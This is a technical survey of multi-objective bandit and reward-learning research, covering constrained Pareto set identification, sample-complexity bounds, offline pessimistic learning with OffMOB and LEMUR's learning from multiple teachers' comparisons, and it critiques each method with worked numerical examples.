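An arm can be on the front because it is excellent on one objective, even if it is unacceptable on another, like a very effective drug that is too toxic to use. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, therefore look for the front among the arms that meet known linear constraints, such as a minimum score on each objective. The learner must also label each rejected arm as either breaking a constraint or dominated by an arm that meets the constraints.

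Suppose that arms must score at least 0.25 on both objectives. A and C fail by 0.25, B passes by 0.15 and D passes by 0.05. The learner can rule out D without checking it against the limit, because B is acceptable and dominates D. Establishing this takes a number of samples proportional to 1/0.1² = 100. Finding all the acceptable arms first and then their front would also require checking D, which is so close to the limit that the check takes a number of samples proportional to 1/0.05² = 400.

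Their algorithm, e-cAPE, avoids such checks. At each step it pulls the arm whose classification is least certain, together with the possibly acceptable arm that comes closest to dominating it. The number of pulls depends on the valid set of reasons that takes the fewest pulls to establish. In the example, A and C contribute 16 each and B and D contribute 100 each, for a total of 232, compared with about 676 for the two-stage approach.

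Kone and colleagues tested e-cAPE on simulations based on two clinical trials. In a trial of secukinumab for rheumatoid arthritis, the arms were four doses and a placebo, and a dose was acceptable if its probability of being effective and its probability of being non-toxic were each at least 40%. The 75 mg dose was close to the limit, but the 150 mg dose was acceptable and dominated it, so this case resembles arm D. The other simulation had 20 COVID-19 vaccination strategies, three immune markers and a minimum antibody response. In both simulations, e-cAPE needed fewer samples than the two-stage approach and an elimination algorithm. All the methods used somewhat narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires, but errors were very rare.

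### The nearest case with a different answer

Bounds based on gaps leave out constants, which makes it hard to compare tasks. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, calculate how many pulls the best possible algorithm needs when δ is small. They compare finding the Pareto front with finding the best arm under a linear weighting or a lexicographic order. A lexicographic order ranks the objectives by priority and considers a lower one only if the arms tie on all the higher ones.

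A learner can be confident in its answer only when the data rule out every case in which the answer would be different. Suppose that the true averages are μ_i, the averages in one such case are ν_i, and the learner spends a share w_i of its pulls on arm i. If the noise on each score is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of the noise on the others, each pull adds on average

½ Σ w_i ‖μ_i − ν_i‖²

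to the evidence against that case, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. The case with the smallest value is the hardest to rule out, so the best algorithm chooses the shares that make this smallest value as large as possible. The characteristic time T is 1 divided by the result. Xue and colleagues prove that any algorithm with an error probability of at most δ needs on average at least

T · (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ)

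pulls, which is close to T log(1/δ) when δ is small.

With two arms, only the difference between their averages matters. Let D be the distance from the true difference to the nearest one that would change the answer. The best algorithm pulls both arms equally often, and the nearest such case moves each arm's averages by D/2. Each pull therefore adds ½(D/2)² = D²/8 to the evidence, so

T = 8/D².

Suppose there are four objectives and two arms, each ahead by 0.5 on two of the objectives. Both arms are on the front. This answer changes only if one arm loses both of its leads, so D² = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and T = 16. Under a lexicographic order, the arm that is ahead on the top-priority objective wins. That answer changes as soon as this one lead disappears, so D² = 0.25 and T = 32. With δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, so to leading order, finding the front takes about 48 pulls and finding the lexicographic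 winner takes about 96.

Confirming that both arms are on the front therefore takes half as many pulls as picking a single winner, because the evidence from several objectives adds up. With M objectives split evenly, confirming the front is M/2 times as fast. Auer and colleagues' gaps don't capture this, since each arm's gap would be 0.5 whether it was better on two objectives or twenty.

The Pareto task can also be harder than the lexicographic one. Suppose one arm leads another by 1 on three objectives and by 0.1 on the fourth, and the first objective has top priority. The lexicographic task has T = 8. In the Pareto task, the learner has to confirm every lead to show that one arm dominates the other. The answer changes if the lead of 0.1 disappears, so D² = 0.01 and T = 800.

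### How many pulls an actual algorithm needs

After every pull, Xue and colleagues' algorithm, OATS, measures its evidence against the nearest case with a different Pareto front, and it stops when that evidence passes a threshold. Until then, it spreads a small, shrinking share of its pulls equally over all arms and divides the rest in the proportions that would be best if its current estimates were right. As δ approaches zero, its average number of pulls approaches T log(1/δ).

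At ordinary confidence levels, OATS needs many more pulls than T log(1/δ), where T is the characteristic time. One test with δ = 0.05 had two arms and eight objectives, with each arm ahead by 1 on four of them. T was 2, which gives an estimate of 6 pulls, but OATS took 107 on average. Most of the difference comes from its conservative stopping threshold, which is about 49 by then, whereas log(1/δ) is 3. T predicts relative difficulty much better. When one arm was ahead on only one objective and the other on seven, T was four times as high and OATS took 447 pulls, also about four times as many.

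Finding the nearest case with a different answer can also take a lot of computation when there are many arms and objectives. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Bandits* (Crepon et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for finding the Pareto front that needs the fewest possible samples when δ is small. Its running time per round grows as K·p^M, where K is the number of arms, p the number on the front and M the number of objectives. With 20 arms, five of them on the front, K·p^M is 2,500 for three objectives and about 195 million for ten.

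### Seeing every objective or only one

A pull may not reveal all the scores. For example, a laboratory might have to pay for a separate test for each immune marker. Xue and colleagues compare vector feedback, which reveals all M scores of the chosen arm, with coordinate feedback, which reveals one score of the learner's choice. They prove that coordinate feedback takes between one and M times as long as vector feedback. The table applies their formulas to two arms with four objectives and leads of 0.5.

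| Task | T when each pull reveals all four scores | T when each pull reveals one score |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, one arm ahead on all four | 32 | 128 |
| Pareto, each arm ahead on two | 16 | 64 |
| Lexicographic, either case | 32 | 32 |

To confirm that one arm dominates the other, the learner must check all four objectives. With coordinate feedback, it has to divide its pulls among them, so it needs four times as many pulls as it would if each pull showed all four. In the lexicographic task, only the top-priority objective matters, so seeing the others doesn't reduce the number of pulls needed.

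When each arm is ahead on two objectives, the Pareto task is faster than the lexicographic task under vector feedback but slower under coordinate feedback. Which task costs less in practice therefore depends on whether most of the expense comes from pulling arms or measuring objectives. If treating a patient is expensive and extra blood tests are cheap, pulls are the right thing to count. The number of scores is a better measure when human graders charge for each criterion.

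A task with several objectives can even be faster than its easiest single-objective version. Suppose one arm is ahead by 0.5 on all four objectives and the user weights them equally. Each objective alone has T = 32, but adding the scores averages out much of the noise, so T falls to 8. The lexicographic task is equally fast if the learner knows in advance that all objectives rank the arms in the same order. The Pareto task needs at least four objectives for such a gain, with each arm substantially ahead on some of them.

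Xue and colleagues found that real language models rarely meet these conditions. They took GPT-4's average ratings of four models on five criteria from HELM Instruct, a public benchmark, and simulated noise around them. For most pairs of models, the Pareto and linear tasks were slower than the easiest single-objective task. In one problem with all four models and a linear weighting, OATS needed 61,797 pulls on average, compared with 87,600 for equal sampling. These numbers depend on the noise level, which the researchers chose, but a test set of 678 prompts, the number in the benchmark data, may well be too small to distinguish good models.

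### What correlated noise would change

Xue and colleagues assume that noise is independent across objectives, which is often unrealistic. A patient in poor health may do badly on every outcome, and a lenient grader may give an answer high marks on all criteria. Correlated scores like these contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

Suppose the noise on every pair of the four objectives has correlation ρ, and the learner knows this. The squared length of a vector x in the two-arm formula then becomes xᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The characteristic time of the lexicographic task stays at 32 because that task uses only one objective. If each arm is ahead by 0.5 on two objectives, the characteristic time of the Pareto task becomes 16(1 + ρ), which is 24 at ρ = 0.5 and approaches 32 as ρ approaches 1, so its advantage over the lexicographic task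 disappears. For the user with equal weights and one arm ahead on all four objectives, the characteristic time becomes 8(1 + 3ρ), which is 20 at ρ = 0.5.

A learner that wrongly assumes independence may therefore overestimate its evidence and stop too early. The elimination methods avoid this problem because they check each objective separately, so their guarantees hold under any correlation. Kim and colleagues explicitly allow for correlation. Correlation matters when e-cAPE checks the constraints. If nothing is known about the correlations between d objectives, e-cAPE has to make the intervals for these checks √d times as wide, which can require d times as many pulls.

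### When the front moves

Patients who join a long clinical trial near the end may differ from those who joined at the start. *Vector preference-based contextual bandits under distributional shifts* (Shukla and Kumar, 2025) studies a contextual bandit in which the mix of contexts, such as kinds of patient, changes at an unknown time. Each arm's effect on a given kind of patient stays the same, but each kind has its own Pareto front, so different fronts matter after the change.

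Shukla and Kumar also generalize dominance with a preference cone, a set of directions that count as improvements. One arm dominates another if the difference between their average scores lies in the cone. For ordinary Pareto dominance, the cone contains every direction in which no score falls. With a narrower cone, fewer directions count as improvements, so more arms can remain undominated. In their example with ten arms, four are on the ordinary front, but seven are undominated when the cone requires the gain on each objective to be at least 60% of the gain on the other.

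A wider cone can express partial knowledge of users' weights. If every user puts a weight between 0.5 and 0.9 on the first objective, arm A is at least as good as B, C and D for all of them. The front then shrinks to A alone, and the learner doesn't need thousands of pulls to tell B and D apart.

Shukla and Kumar's algorithm divides the contexts into bins and keeps a list of arms that may be on the front in each bin. It splits a bin once it has enough data there that the bin's width matters more than the noise. When the mix of patients changes, new patients often fall into bins that already contain data. How much the old data help depends on how often earlier patients resembled the new ones. Shukla and Kumar measure the shift by averaging, over new contexts, 1 divided by the probability of an old context nearby. A new patient contributes 10 to this average if 10% of earlier patients were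 similar, and 100 if 1% were.

They define regret as the distance between the true front and the front of the arms that the policy might choose, summed over all rounds after the change. The distance depends on how much an arm's scores would have to be multiplied so that no arm in the other set beats it on every objective. If the policy chooses only D, for example, D's scores would have to be multiplied by 4/3 to match B's, so the distance is log(4/3), or about 0.29. They also measure the distance in the other direction, from the true front to the policy's arms, but it is always zero because no arm beats a front arm on every objective. A policy that always chooses A therefore has no regret, as with Pareto regret.

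The regret bounds are also hard to interpret. They shrink as the number of rounds grows, which a sum of nonnegative losses cannot do, so they may be meant as averages per round. They also get worse when rewards vary more smoothly with the context, although Shukla and Kumar write that the bounds improve.

In simulations with two objectives and 50,000 rounds, Shukla and Kumar placed the change at round 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000. Regret after the change was lower when the algorithm had more rounds before it, and higher when there were more arms or the change was larger. They compared the algorithm only with choosing arms at random.

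## Learning the whole front from logged decisions

Every method in the last section chooses which arm to test next. Many organizations can't do that, because experiments would harm patients or annoy customers, but they do have records of past decisions. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2023) describes a film-streaming company that uses such records to learn which recommendations get the most clicks. The resulting policy recommends too many recent films. When the company adds a penalty for recent films and retrains, the new policy recommends mostly classics. Learning all the trade-offs from the records at once would avoid this repeated retraining.

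*Offline Multi-Objective Bandits* (Cheng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents OffMOB, which learns a single preference-aware policy from a log. Each record contains a context, the arm an earlier policy chose, and the reward vector that followed. Cheng and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of this problem, but Alizadeh and colleagues had already worked on it. Their method produces a small set of policies with a large hypervolume, from which a designer picks one, while OffMOB accepts any preference vector.

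### Why a rarely tried arm can look best

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates the main danger using an example with a single objective. The best arm always yields 0.5, and every other arm yields 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains many pulls of the best arm and one pull of a poor arm that happened to yield 1, the poor arm has the highest average, and a learner that picks the arm with the highest average will choose it. With ten poor arms that each appear once, the chance that at least one yielded 1 is 94%.

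An online learner would soon correct this mistake by pulling the lucky arm again and seeing worse results, but an offline learner gets no new results. A longer log doesn't necessarily help. The same paper proves that for any log length of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best arm makes up more than 90% of the records, yet picking the arm with the highest average loses almost 0.3 per decision.

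The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each arm by its lower confidence bound. With K arms, the paper subtracts √(log(2K/δ)/(2N)) from the average of an arm with N records, where δ is the accepted chance of error. For 11 arms and δ = 0.05, this penalty is 1.74 for an arm with one record and 0.055 for an arm with 1,000. The lucky arm's lower bound is then −0.74 and the best arm's is 0.445, so the learner picks the best arm. Online algorithms use upper bounds because they learn something when an uncertain arm turns out badly, whereas an offline learner bears the loss without learning from it.

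In this simple setting, if the best arm makes up more than half of the log, copying the most frequent arm works even better than pessimism. But copying can't serve users whose preferences favor different arms, because only one arm can make up more than half of the log.

Chance variation in the logged rewards also does more harm when there are several objectives. An arm whose rewards were high by chance on all of them appears to dominate arms that are really on the front, so the learner may choose it for many different preferences.

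### How OffMOB learns and chooses

OffMOB describes each arm in each context by a list of features x_a, such as facts about a user and a film. For each objective, it trains one neural network to predict the score from these features. Each network covers all arms, so results for one film help predict results for similar films. A prediction is therefore unreliable when the features are unlike those in the log, even if the arm itself appears often.

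The algorithm goes through the log once. For each record, it adjusts every network slightly to reduce the squared error of that network's prediction. An extra term in the loss keeps the network's weights close to their starting values. The term is included because, in theory, a very wide network whose weights barely move behaves almost like a linear model, and linear models have standard formulas for uncertainty. The features of this linear model are the network's gradient g, which measures how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly.

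For objective i, the lower confidence bound is

L_i(x_a) = f_i(x_a) − β√(g_iᵀΛ_i⁻¹g_i),

where f_i is the network's prediction, Λ_i summarizes the gradients of the logged records, and β sets the degree of pessimism. This is Tsai and Tran's exploration bonus with the sign reversed, except that g covers all the network's weights instead of only its last hidden layer. Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*, had already used the same bound for a single objective, in an algorithm called NeuraLCB.

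For a user with preference vector w, OffMOB picks the arm with the smallest value of

max_i w_i · (z_i − L_i(x_a)),

where z is the ideal point. This is the Tchebycheff rule with lower bounds in place of known scores.

### An example in which pessimism changes the choice

In this example, the log for the four arms from the last section contains 400 records each for A, B and C, but only four for D. The averages for A, B and C match their true scores. D's true scores are (0.3, 0.3), but its four results happened to average (0.6, 0.6). The penalty is simplified to 1/√N, which is 0.05 for the first three arms and 0.5 for D. The ideal point is (1, 1), and the user weights both objectives equally.

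| Arm | Records | Logged average | Lower bound | Shortfall from average | Pessimistic shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | (1, 0) | (0.95, −0.05) | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| B | 400 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 400 | (0, 1) | (−0.05, 0.95) | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| D | 4 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.45 |

A greedy learner, which trusts the averages, picks D. The pessimistic learner picks B, which really is the best arm for this user.

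The greedy learner makes the same mistake for every user whose weight on the first objective is between 0.29 and 0.71, which is 43% of the possible weights. The pessimistic learner picks B for weights between 0.382 and 0.618, very close to the correct range of 0.375 to 0.625. Averaged over all weights, the extra shortfall compared with always choosing the best arm is 0.039 for the greedy learner and about 0.0001 for the pessimistic one.

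If D really were worth (0.6, 0.6), pessimism would be a mistake, because the learner would still pick B. Four records are too few to distinguish a good arm from a lucky one. The learner would switch to D once the log contained 17 records of it with the same average.

### The preference enters when a decision is made

At every training step, OffMOB draws random preference vectors and computes which arm it would choose for each. Its updates use only the logged features and scores, so removing this sampling would leave the trained networks exactly the same. BaRP's training looks similar, but its preference vector goes into the network and affects the update.

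OffMOB's single policy is therefore a set of reward estimates plus a choice rule. An operator can replace the Tchebycheff rule with linear weights, or with a minimum score on one objective, without retraining. If the log also recorded another outcome, such as whether users finished the film, the operator can add that objective by training one more network. Because the networks don't take a preference vector as input, they can't fail on one that was missing from training.

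OffMOB's main disadvantage is that it has to score every arm for each decision. With 30 arms and three objectives, that takes 90 predictions and 90 penalties. This needs little compute when the arms are a list of films, but it is impossible when they are all the answers a language model could write.

Other recent offline methods do learn from the preference vector. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy for sequential problems that takes the preference vector and the desired future reward on each objective as inputs. In *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data*, Yao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) pretrain a network on many synthetic problems. Given a small dataset from a new problem, this network generates a second model that turns any preference vector directly into a proposed solution. Both approaches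 avoid scoring every option, but changing the choice rule would probably require retraining.

### What the log has to contain

Pessimism works with much less data than one might expect, because the log only has to cover the arms that are best for somebody. The argument takes three steps, assuming that every true score lies within its confidence interval:

1. The chosen arm's true shortfall is at most its pessimistic shortfall, because its lower bounds are no higher than its true scores.
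2. Its pessimistic shortfall is at most that of the best arm, because otherwise OffMOB would have chosen the best arm.
3. The best arm's pessimistic shortfall exceeds its true shortfall by at most twice its penalty, multiplied by a weight.

The pessimistic learner's loss therefore depends on how well the log covers the best arm, and the other arms can be almost absent. In the example, B's penalty is 0.05 and each weight is 0.5, so this learner can lose at most 0.05 compared with B. A greedy learner's limit also depends on the penalty of the arm it picks, and is 0.275 if it picks D, whose penalty is 0.5. Alizadeh and colleagues prove the same difference for hypervolume. Their guarantee for the pessimistic method depends only on the uncertainty of the best set of policies, while their guarantee for the greedy method also depends on the uncertainty of the set it selects.

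With several objectives, different users have different best arms, and the log has to cover all of them. Cheng and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient κ. For every context in the log and every preference vector, the logging policy must have chosen the best arm with probability at least 1/κ. If it chose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, then κ is 10, because C is the best arm for some users. If it never chose C, no finite κ exists and the guarantee fails, even for users whose best arm is A.

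This requirement gets harder to meet as the front grows. If ten arms are each best for some preference, at least one of them has a logging probability of 10% or less, so κ is at least 10 even for an ideal log.

Cheng and colleagues measure the loss by the extra Tchebycheff shortfall compared with the best policy, averaged over contexts and over all preference vectors with equal probability. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is at most on the order of

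mκ√(d̃ log(nK/λ)/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

Here m is the number of objectives, n the number of records, K the number of arms and λ the strength of the term that keeps the weights near their starting values. The effective dimension d̃ measures how many independent directions the gradients vary in, which is often far fewer than the number of weights. The bound shrinks as 1/√n. Its first term is proportional to both m and κ, so offsetting a doubling of either takes about four times as many records.

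The factor m is probably avoidable. The Tchebycheff rule depends only on the largest weighted shortfall, so errors on different objectives don't accumulate, and none of the three steps above multiplies by the number of objectives.

More worryingly, Cheng and colleagues define a policy's reward in the theorem as an average over its random choices, so the best policy in their comparison could be one that chooses between arms by coin flip. With equal weights, for example, flipping a coin between A and C beats always choosing B, the best single arm, by 0.05. OffMOB always picks a single arm, so more data can't close this gap. The bound can therefore hold only if the comparison excludes policies that randomize.

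The bound also applies to OffMOB's final policy. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues proved their bound for a policy drawn at random from all the intermediate ones. Their proof tests each intermediate policy on the next record, which that policy hasn't seen yet, but no unseen record is left for the final policy. Cheng and colleagues state their theorem without a proof, so it isn't clear how they deal with the missing record.

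### Tests on synthetic data

All the experiments used simulated problems with three objectives, 30 arms, 20 features per arm and up to 2,000 records. Cheng and colleagues tried three kinds of reward function: the square of a weighted sum of the features, a more general quadratic function, and a cosine. They repeated each experiment five times and compared OffMOB with five other methods, all of which used the Tchebycheff rule:

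| Method | Model of each objective | Uses lower bounds? |
|---|---|---|
| OffMOB | Trained neural network | Yes |
| MONeuralGreedy | Trained neural network | No |
| MONeuralLinLCB | Linear model on the gradients of an untrained network | Yes |
| MONeuralLinGreedy | Linear model on the gradients of an untrained network | No |
| MOLinLCB | Linear model on the original features | Yes |
| MOKernLCB | Kernel model, which predicts from similar records | Yes |

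OffMOB had the lowest loss on all three kinds of function, and on the first kind it stayed ahead at noise levels of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Its clear lead over MONeuralGreedy is the best evidence for pessimism, since the two methods differ only in the penalty. The two methods with untrained networks did almost equally badly with and without lower bounds. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pessimism doesn't help when the model can't represent the reward function, because its uncertainty estimates are then unreliable too.

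The comparison with the greedy version somewhat favors OffMOB, because Cheng and colleagues chose its β from six values between 0.01 and 10, while the greedy version has no such setting to tune. OffMOB is nearly greedy at β = 0.01, so the best of the six settings is unlikely to do much worse than the greedy version. Cheng and colleagues don't say what data they used to choose β. In a simulation one can measure the true loss for each value, but someone with only a log can't, and a badly chosen β would make the policy either not cautious enough or too cautious.

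The experiments' good results also provide little evidence about the error bound, because they come from a practical approximation that the theorem doesn't cover. The theory needs extremely wide networks. In Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' proof for one objective, the width must grow as n⁴K⁴, which would be about 10¹⁹ for 2,000 records and 30 arms, but the networks in the experiments had a width of 50. Cheng and colleagues also kept only the diagonal of each Λ_i to save computation, which ignores how the gradients for different weights vary together.

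OffMOB was not tested on real data. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues had tested NeuraLCB on four real datasets, including one of edible and poisonous mushrooms and one of handwritten digits. NeuraLCB beat its greedy version by a large margin on these datasets, but the two were about equal on one of the synthetic functions. Real data might therefore suit OffMOB too, although those datasets had only one objective.

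### Logs that favor one trade-off

The simulated logs were unusually well suited to OffMOB. The logging policy picked a random arm from the true Pareto front 90% of the time and a random arm from all 30 otherwise. If the three objectives were independent, about nine arms would be on the front in a typical round, and the policy would pick each one about 10% of the time. So κ would be around 10, and the arms on the front would have the smallest penalties.

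Alizadeh and colleagues used the same kind of log and varied its share of random choices. As the log became more uniform, the advantage of pessimism disappeared, because all the policies became about equally uncertain. OffMOB's lead over its greedy version might shrink in the same way, but Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the logging policy.

A real log is more likely to come from a system that pursued one trade-off. Suppose a company showed the film most likely to be clicked 90% of the time and chose at random among 30 films the other 10%. The best film for a user who cares about something else might then have a logging probability of only 0.33%, so κ would be 300. For the same accuracy, the error bound would require about 900 times as many records as with a κ of 10.

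With such a log, a pessimistic learner can do worse than a greedy one. Suppose the log contains 400 records of A but only four each of B and C, and all the averages happen to be exactly right. A greedy learner would make the right choice for everyone. With the same penalties as before, the pessimistic learner never picks B, whose lower bounds are now (−0.1, −0.1). It also picks A for users with a weight of 0.42 on the first objective, although they care more about the second. Its average loss over all weights is 0.033, nearly as high as the greedy learner's loss in the earlier example. The policy still accepts any preference vector, but the old system's trade-off influences what users get.

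An operator could check for this before deployment by looking at the penalties of the arms that seem best for each preference. If the penalties are large for one group of users, the operator needs to run new experiments to collect data for that group. *Multi-Objective Neural Bandits with Random Scalarization* covers the online version of the problem, where the learner collects this data using upper confidence bounds or Thompson sampling.

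### Finding the ideal point

OffMOB also needs an ideal point, which Cheng and colleagues define as the best score any policy could achieve on each objective in the current context. This point depends on the true reward functions, which the learner doesn't know, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain how to obtain it. In a simulation, one can calculate it from the functions that generated the data.

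Sometimes a natural limit can serve as the ideal point, such as an accuracy of 100% or a cost of zero. Otherwise the operator has to estimate the ideal point, and the estimate affects the choices. In the example with four arms, suppose a fifth arm appears once in the log with scores of (1.5, 0). Its penalty is 1, so OffMOB won't choose it for the user with equal weights. But if the operator takes the highest average on each objective as the ideal point, that point moves from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1). B's pessimistic shortfall rises from 0.325 to 0.575, while A's stays at 0.525, so the user now gets A instead of B. Taking the highest lower bound on each objective avoids this, because the fifth arm's lower bound on the first objective is only 0.5. The ideal point is then (0.95, 0.95), and B is again the best choice.

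## Learning several reward functions from comparisons

OffMOB learns from records that contain a measured score for every objective, but some objectives are not measured. Someone who watches two videos of a robot can often say which movement looks smoother but would struggle to score smoothness consistently. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward function for each of several teachers, who only compare pairs of behaviours. It then trains policies that trade off these rewards, with each teacher's reward serving as one objective.

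### How LEMUR trains

In most of the experiments the teachers are programs. Each environment has several hidden reward components, such as speed and energy use, and each teacher has fixed weights on them. A teacher prefers whichever clip has the higher weighted total. The learner sees only the answers, and training goes as follows:

1. An exploring policy moves the robot for 50,000 to 100,000 steps. It earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the recording covers varied behaviour.
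2. LEMUR picks random pairs of 50-step clips from this recording and asks each teacher which clip is better. A session has 200 to 500 pairs per teacher.
3. It trains one neural network per teacher to predict a reward for every step. A clip's score is the sum over its steps, and training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the two scores.
4. It recalculates the rewards of all stored steps with the new networks, so that the policies don't learn from outdated ones.
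5. Six policies train on the stored steps, each maximizing its own weighted sum of the teachers' learned rewards. They share all their experience, and the algorithm adjusts their weights to spread them along the front.

LEMUR repeats steps 2 to 5 at regular intervals and produces six policies, from which each teacher picks a favourite. It does not learn a preference-aware policy, so a user whose weights fall between those of two policies has to use one of the two.

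The simulated teachers also vary their weights slightly from question to question, and the learner is given the weights behind each answer. A teacher with weight 0.6 on speed typically answers with a weight within about 0.09 of that. This helps the network separate the hidden components, but no human could deliberately apply a weight of 0.63 to speed when answering a question. When Adikari and colleagues replaced this feature with ordinary reward models, LEMUR still learned good compromises, though returns were lower and varied more between runs.

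A more serious limitation is that all the clips come from the initial recording. Teachers add labels in later sessions but never see what the trained policies do. If a policy learns to run much faster than the exploring policy ever did, the reward models have to extrapolate, and no teacher can correct them.

### Results on simulated robots

| Environment | Hidden reward components (teacher A's weight / teacher B's weight) |
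|---|---|
| LunarLander, a landing spacecraft | Approaching the pad (0.6 / 0.6), saving main-engine fuel (0.3 / 0.05), saving side-engine fuel (0.05 / 0.3), landing without a crash (0.05 / 0.05) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Moving fast (0.8 / 0.3), jumping high (0.1 / 0.5), saving energy (0.1 / 0.2) |
| Cheetah, a running robot | Moving fast (0.6 / 0.4), saving effort (0.4 / 0.6) |
| MetaWorld, an arm closing a drawer | Getting the drawer closed (0.6 / 0.4), saving effort (0.4 / 0.6) |

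The teachers disagree less than the paper's descriptions suggest. In LunarLander, for example, the two teachers' weights differ only in which engine's fuel matters more, though the paper describes one as preferring precise landings and the other as preferring to save fuel.

Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with five other methods. The Utilitarian agent learns separate rewards but trains one policy on their average, and the Naive agent pools all the labels into one reward model. MORAL learns rewards from demonstrations and uses comparisons to weight them. PbMORL pools the labels into one vector-valued reward model and usually trains six policies, as LEMUR does. FPbRL trains one policy with the generalized Gini index. They also trained an oracle on the teachers' true rewards to show what was achievable.

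LEMUR came closest to the oracle in all four environments. On Cheetah it kept more than 90% of the oracle's return even when the teachers' weights were as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and on Hopper it reached 81% to 97%. The comparison with PbMORL is closer:

| Environment | Hypervolume: LEMUR | PbMORL | Rank correlation with true reward: LEMUR | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 11,000 | 10,900 | not reported | not reported |
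| Hopper | 3.67 million | 2.27 million | 0.945 | 0.512 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| MetaWorld | 2.40 million | 3.03 million | 0.520 | 0.231 |

LEMUR's hypervolume is clearly higher only on Hopper. Pooling is probably most harmful there because Hopper's teachers differ more than those in the other environments.

The Utilitarian and Naive agents hardly improved during training. Adikari and colleagues conclude that merging conflicting rewards into a single number hurts performance. But each of LEMUR's policies also maximizes a single number, and one with nearly equal weights has almost the same goal as the Utilitarian agent. The difference more likely comes from the experience LEMUR's policies share, since performance fell most when they removed that sharing. The scoring also favours LEMUR over methods with one policy, because each teacher's score comes from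 the best of LEMUR's six policies for that teacher, which may not be the same policy for both. High scores for both teachers therefore don't show that any single policy is a good compromise. A test on Cheetah gives better evidence because it scored individual runs by the generalized Gini index. LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886 and PbMORL's scored 3,313.

By default the Cheetah teachers each answered 3,900 questions, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. LEMUR also did reasonably well with 15% of the labels flipped. In a small human test, two members of the research team each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes. Training on one person's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low, crouched gait. LEMUR produced a policy in between, although the researchers judged this only by looking at it.

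### Why a noisier teacher counts for less

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher who prefers one behaviour 73% of the time implies a reward difference of 1, and 88% implies a difference of 2. These percentages depend on how much better the behaviour is and on how consistently the teacher answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models consistency with a temperature T, so that the probability of preferring behaviour a to behaviour b is

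σ((r(a) − r(b))/T).

Doubling T has the same effect as halving every reward difference. A teacher who ranked a pair correctly 90% of the time now does so only 75% of the time, and the learned difference falls from 2.2 to 1.1.

Suppose teacher A values behaviour X above Y by 1, while teacher B values Y above X by 1.5. Y should win under equal weights. But if A has a temperature of 1 and B has a temperature of 2, the learned differences are 1 and 0.75, so X wins. Equal weights on the learned rewards are equivalent to weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the true ones, so B loses influence only because B is less consistent.

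This changes which policy a given weight selects, but not which policies are on the Pareto front, because stretching one axis preserves every dominance relation. If LEMUR spaced its six policies evenly, with weights on A of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the middle four would have effective weights of 0.33, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.89. The policies would crowd towards A's end of the front. Teachers who choose by watching the policies could still find one they like, but a user who states a preference vector would get the wrong trade-off.

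LEMUR's experiments don't test this problem. The simulated teachers make no errors by default, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the learned rewards grow, and the scale of those rewards depends on settings such as training length. These settings were the same for both teachers, and the noise test flipped the same share of each teacher's labels. Adikari and colleagues describe no step that puts the teachers' rewards on a common scale.

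Their main measure of a reward model, rank correlation, can't detect the problem either. They chose it because, they argue, comparisons determine a reward only up to order-preserving transformations. But which arm a linear weighting selects depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. If the learned rewards were the square roots of the true ones, arm B in the earlier examples would move from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.63, 0.63), while A and C stayed at (1, 0) and (0, 1). B would then win at equal weights, although no linear weighting of the true rewards selects it. The ordinary correlations in the paper, such as 0.951 for Hopper, fall under this kind of distortion, but they also ignore scale.

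The missing constant can matter too. In a task that ends early if the robot falls over, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step increases the incentive to stay upright, although it does not change any comparison between 50-step clips.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

The simplest fix is to rescale the rewards after learning them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a method for training software-writing agents, fits Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons within each task, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If noise halves all of a teacher's scores, it also halves the standard deviation, so the rescaled scores stay the same. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking items, rescales each objective so that the worst candidate for a request gets about 0 and the best gets 1.

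Rescaling also removes real differences in how much is at stake. In the example with X and Y, either method makes the difference between X and Y equally large for both teachers, so equal weights produce a tie, although Y is better overall. Rescaling also gives an objective on which the candidates barely differ as much influence as one on which they differ greatly.

Measuring each teacher's consistency avoids this. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that the teachers' consistency can be measured on one scale if they all compare the same pair of items. If one teacher picks the better item 73% of the time and another picks it 62%, the log-odds are 1 and 0.5, so the first is twice as consistent. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) instead learns a trust parameter for each expert along with the reward. The parameter is near zero for experts who answer at random and negative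 for those who systematically choose the worse option.

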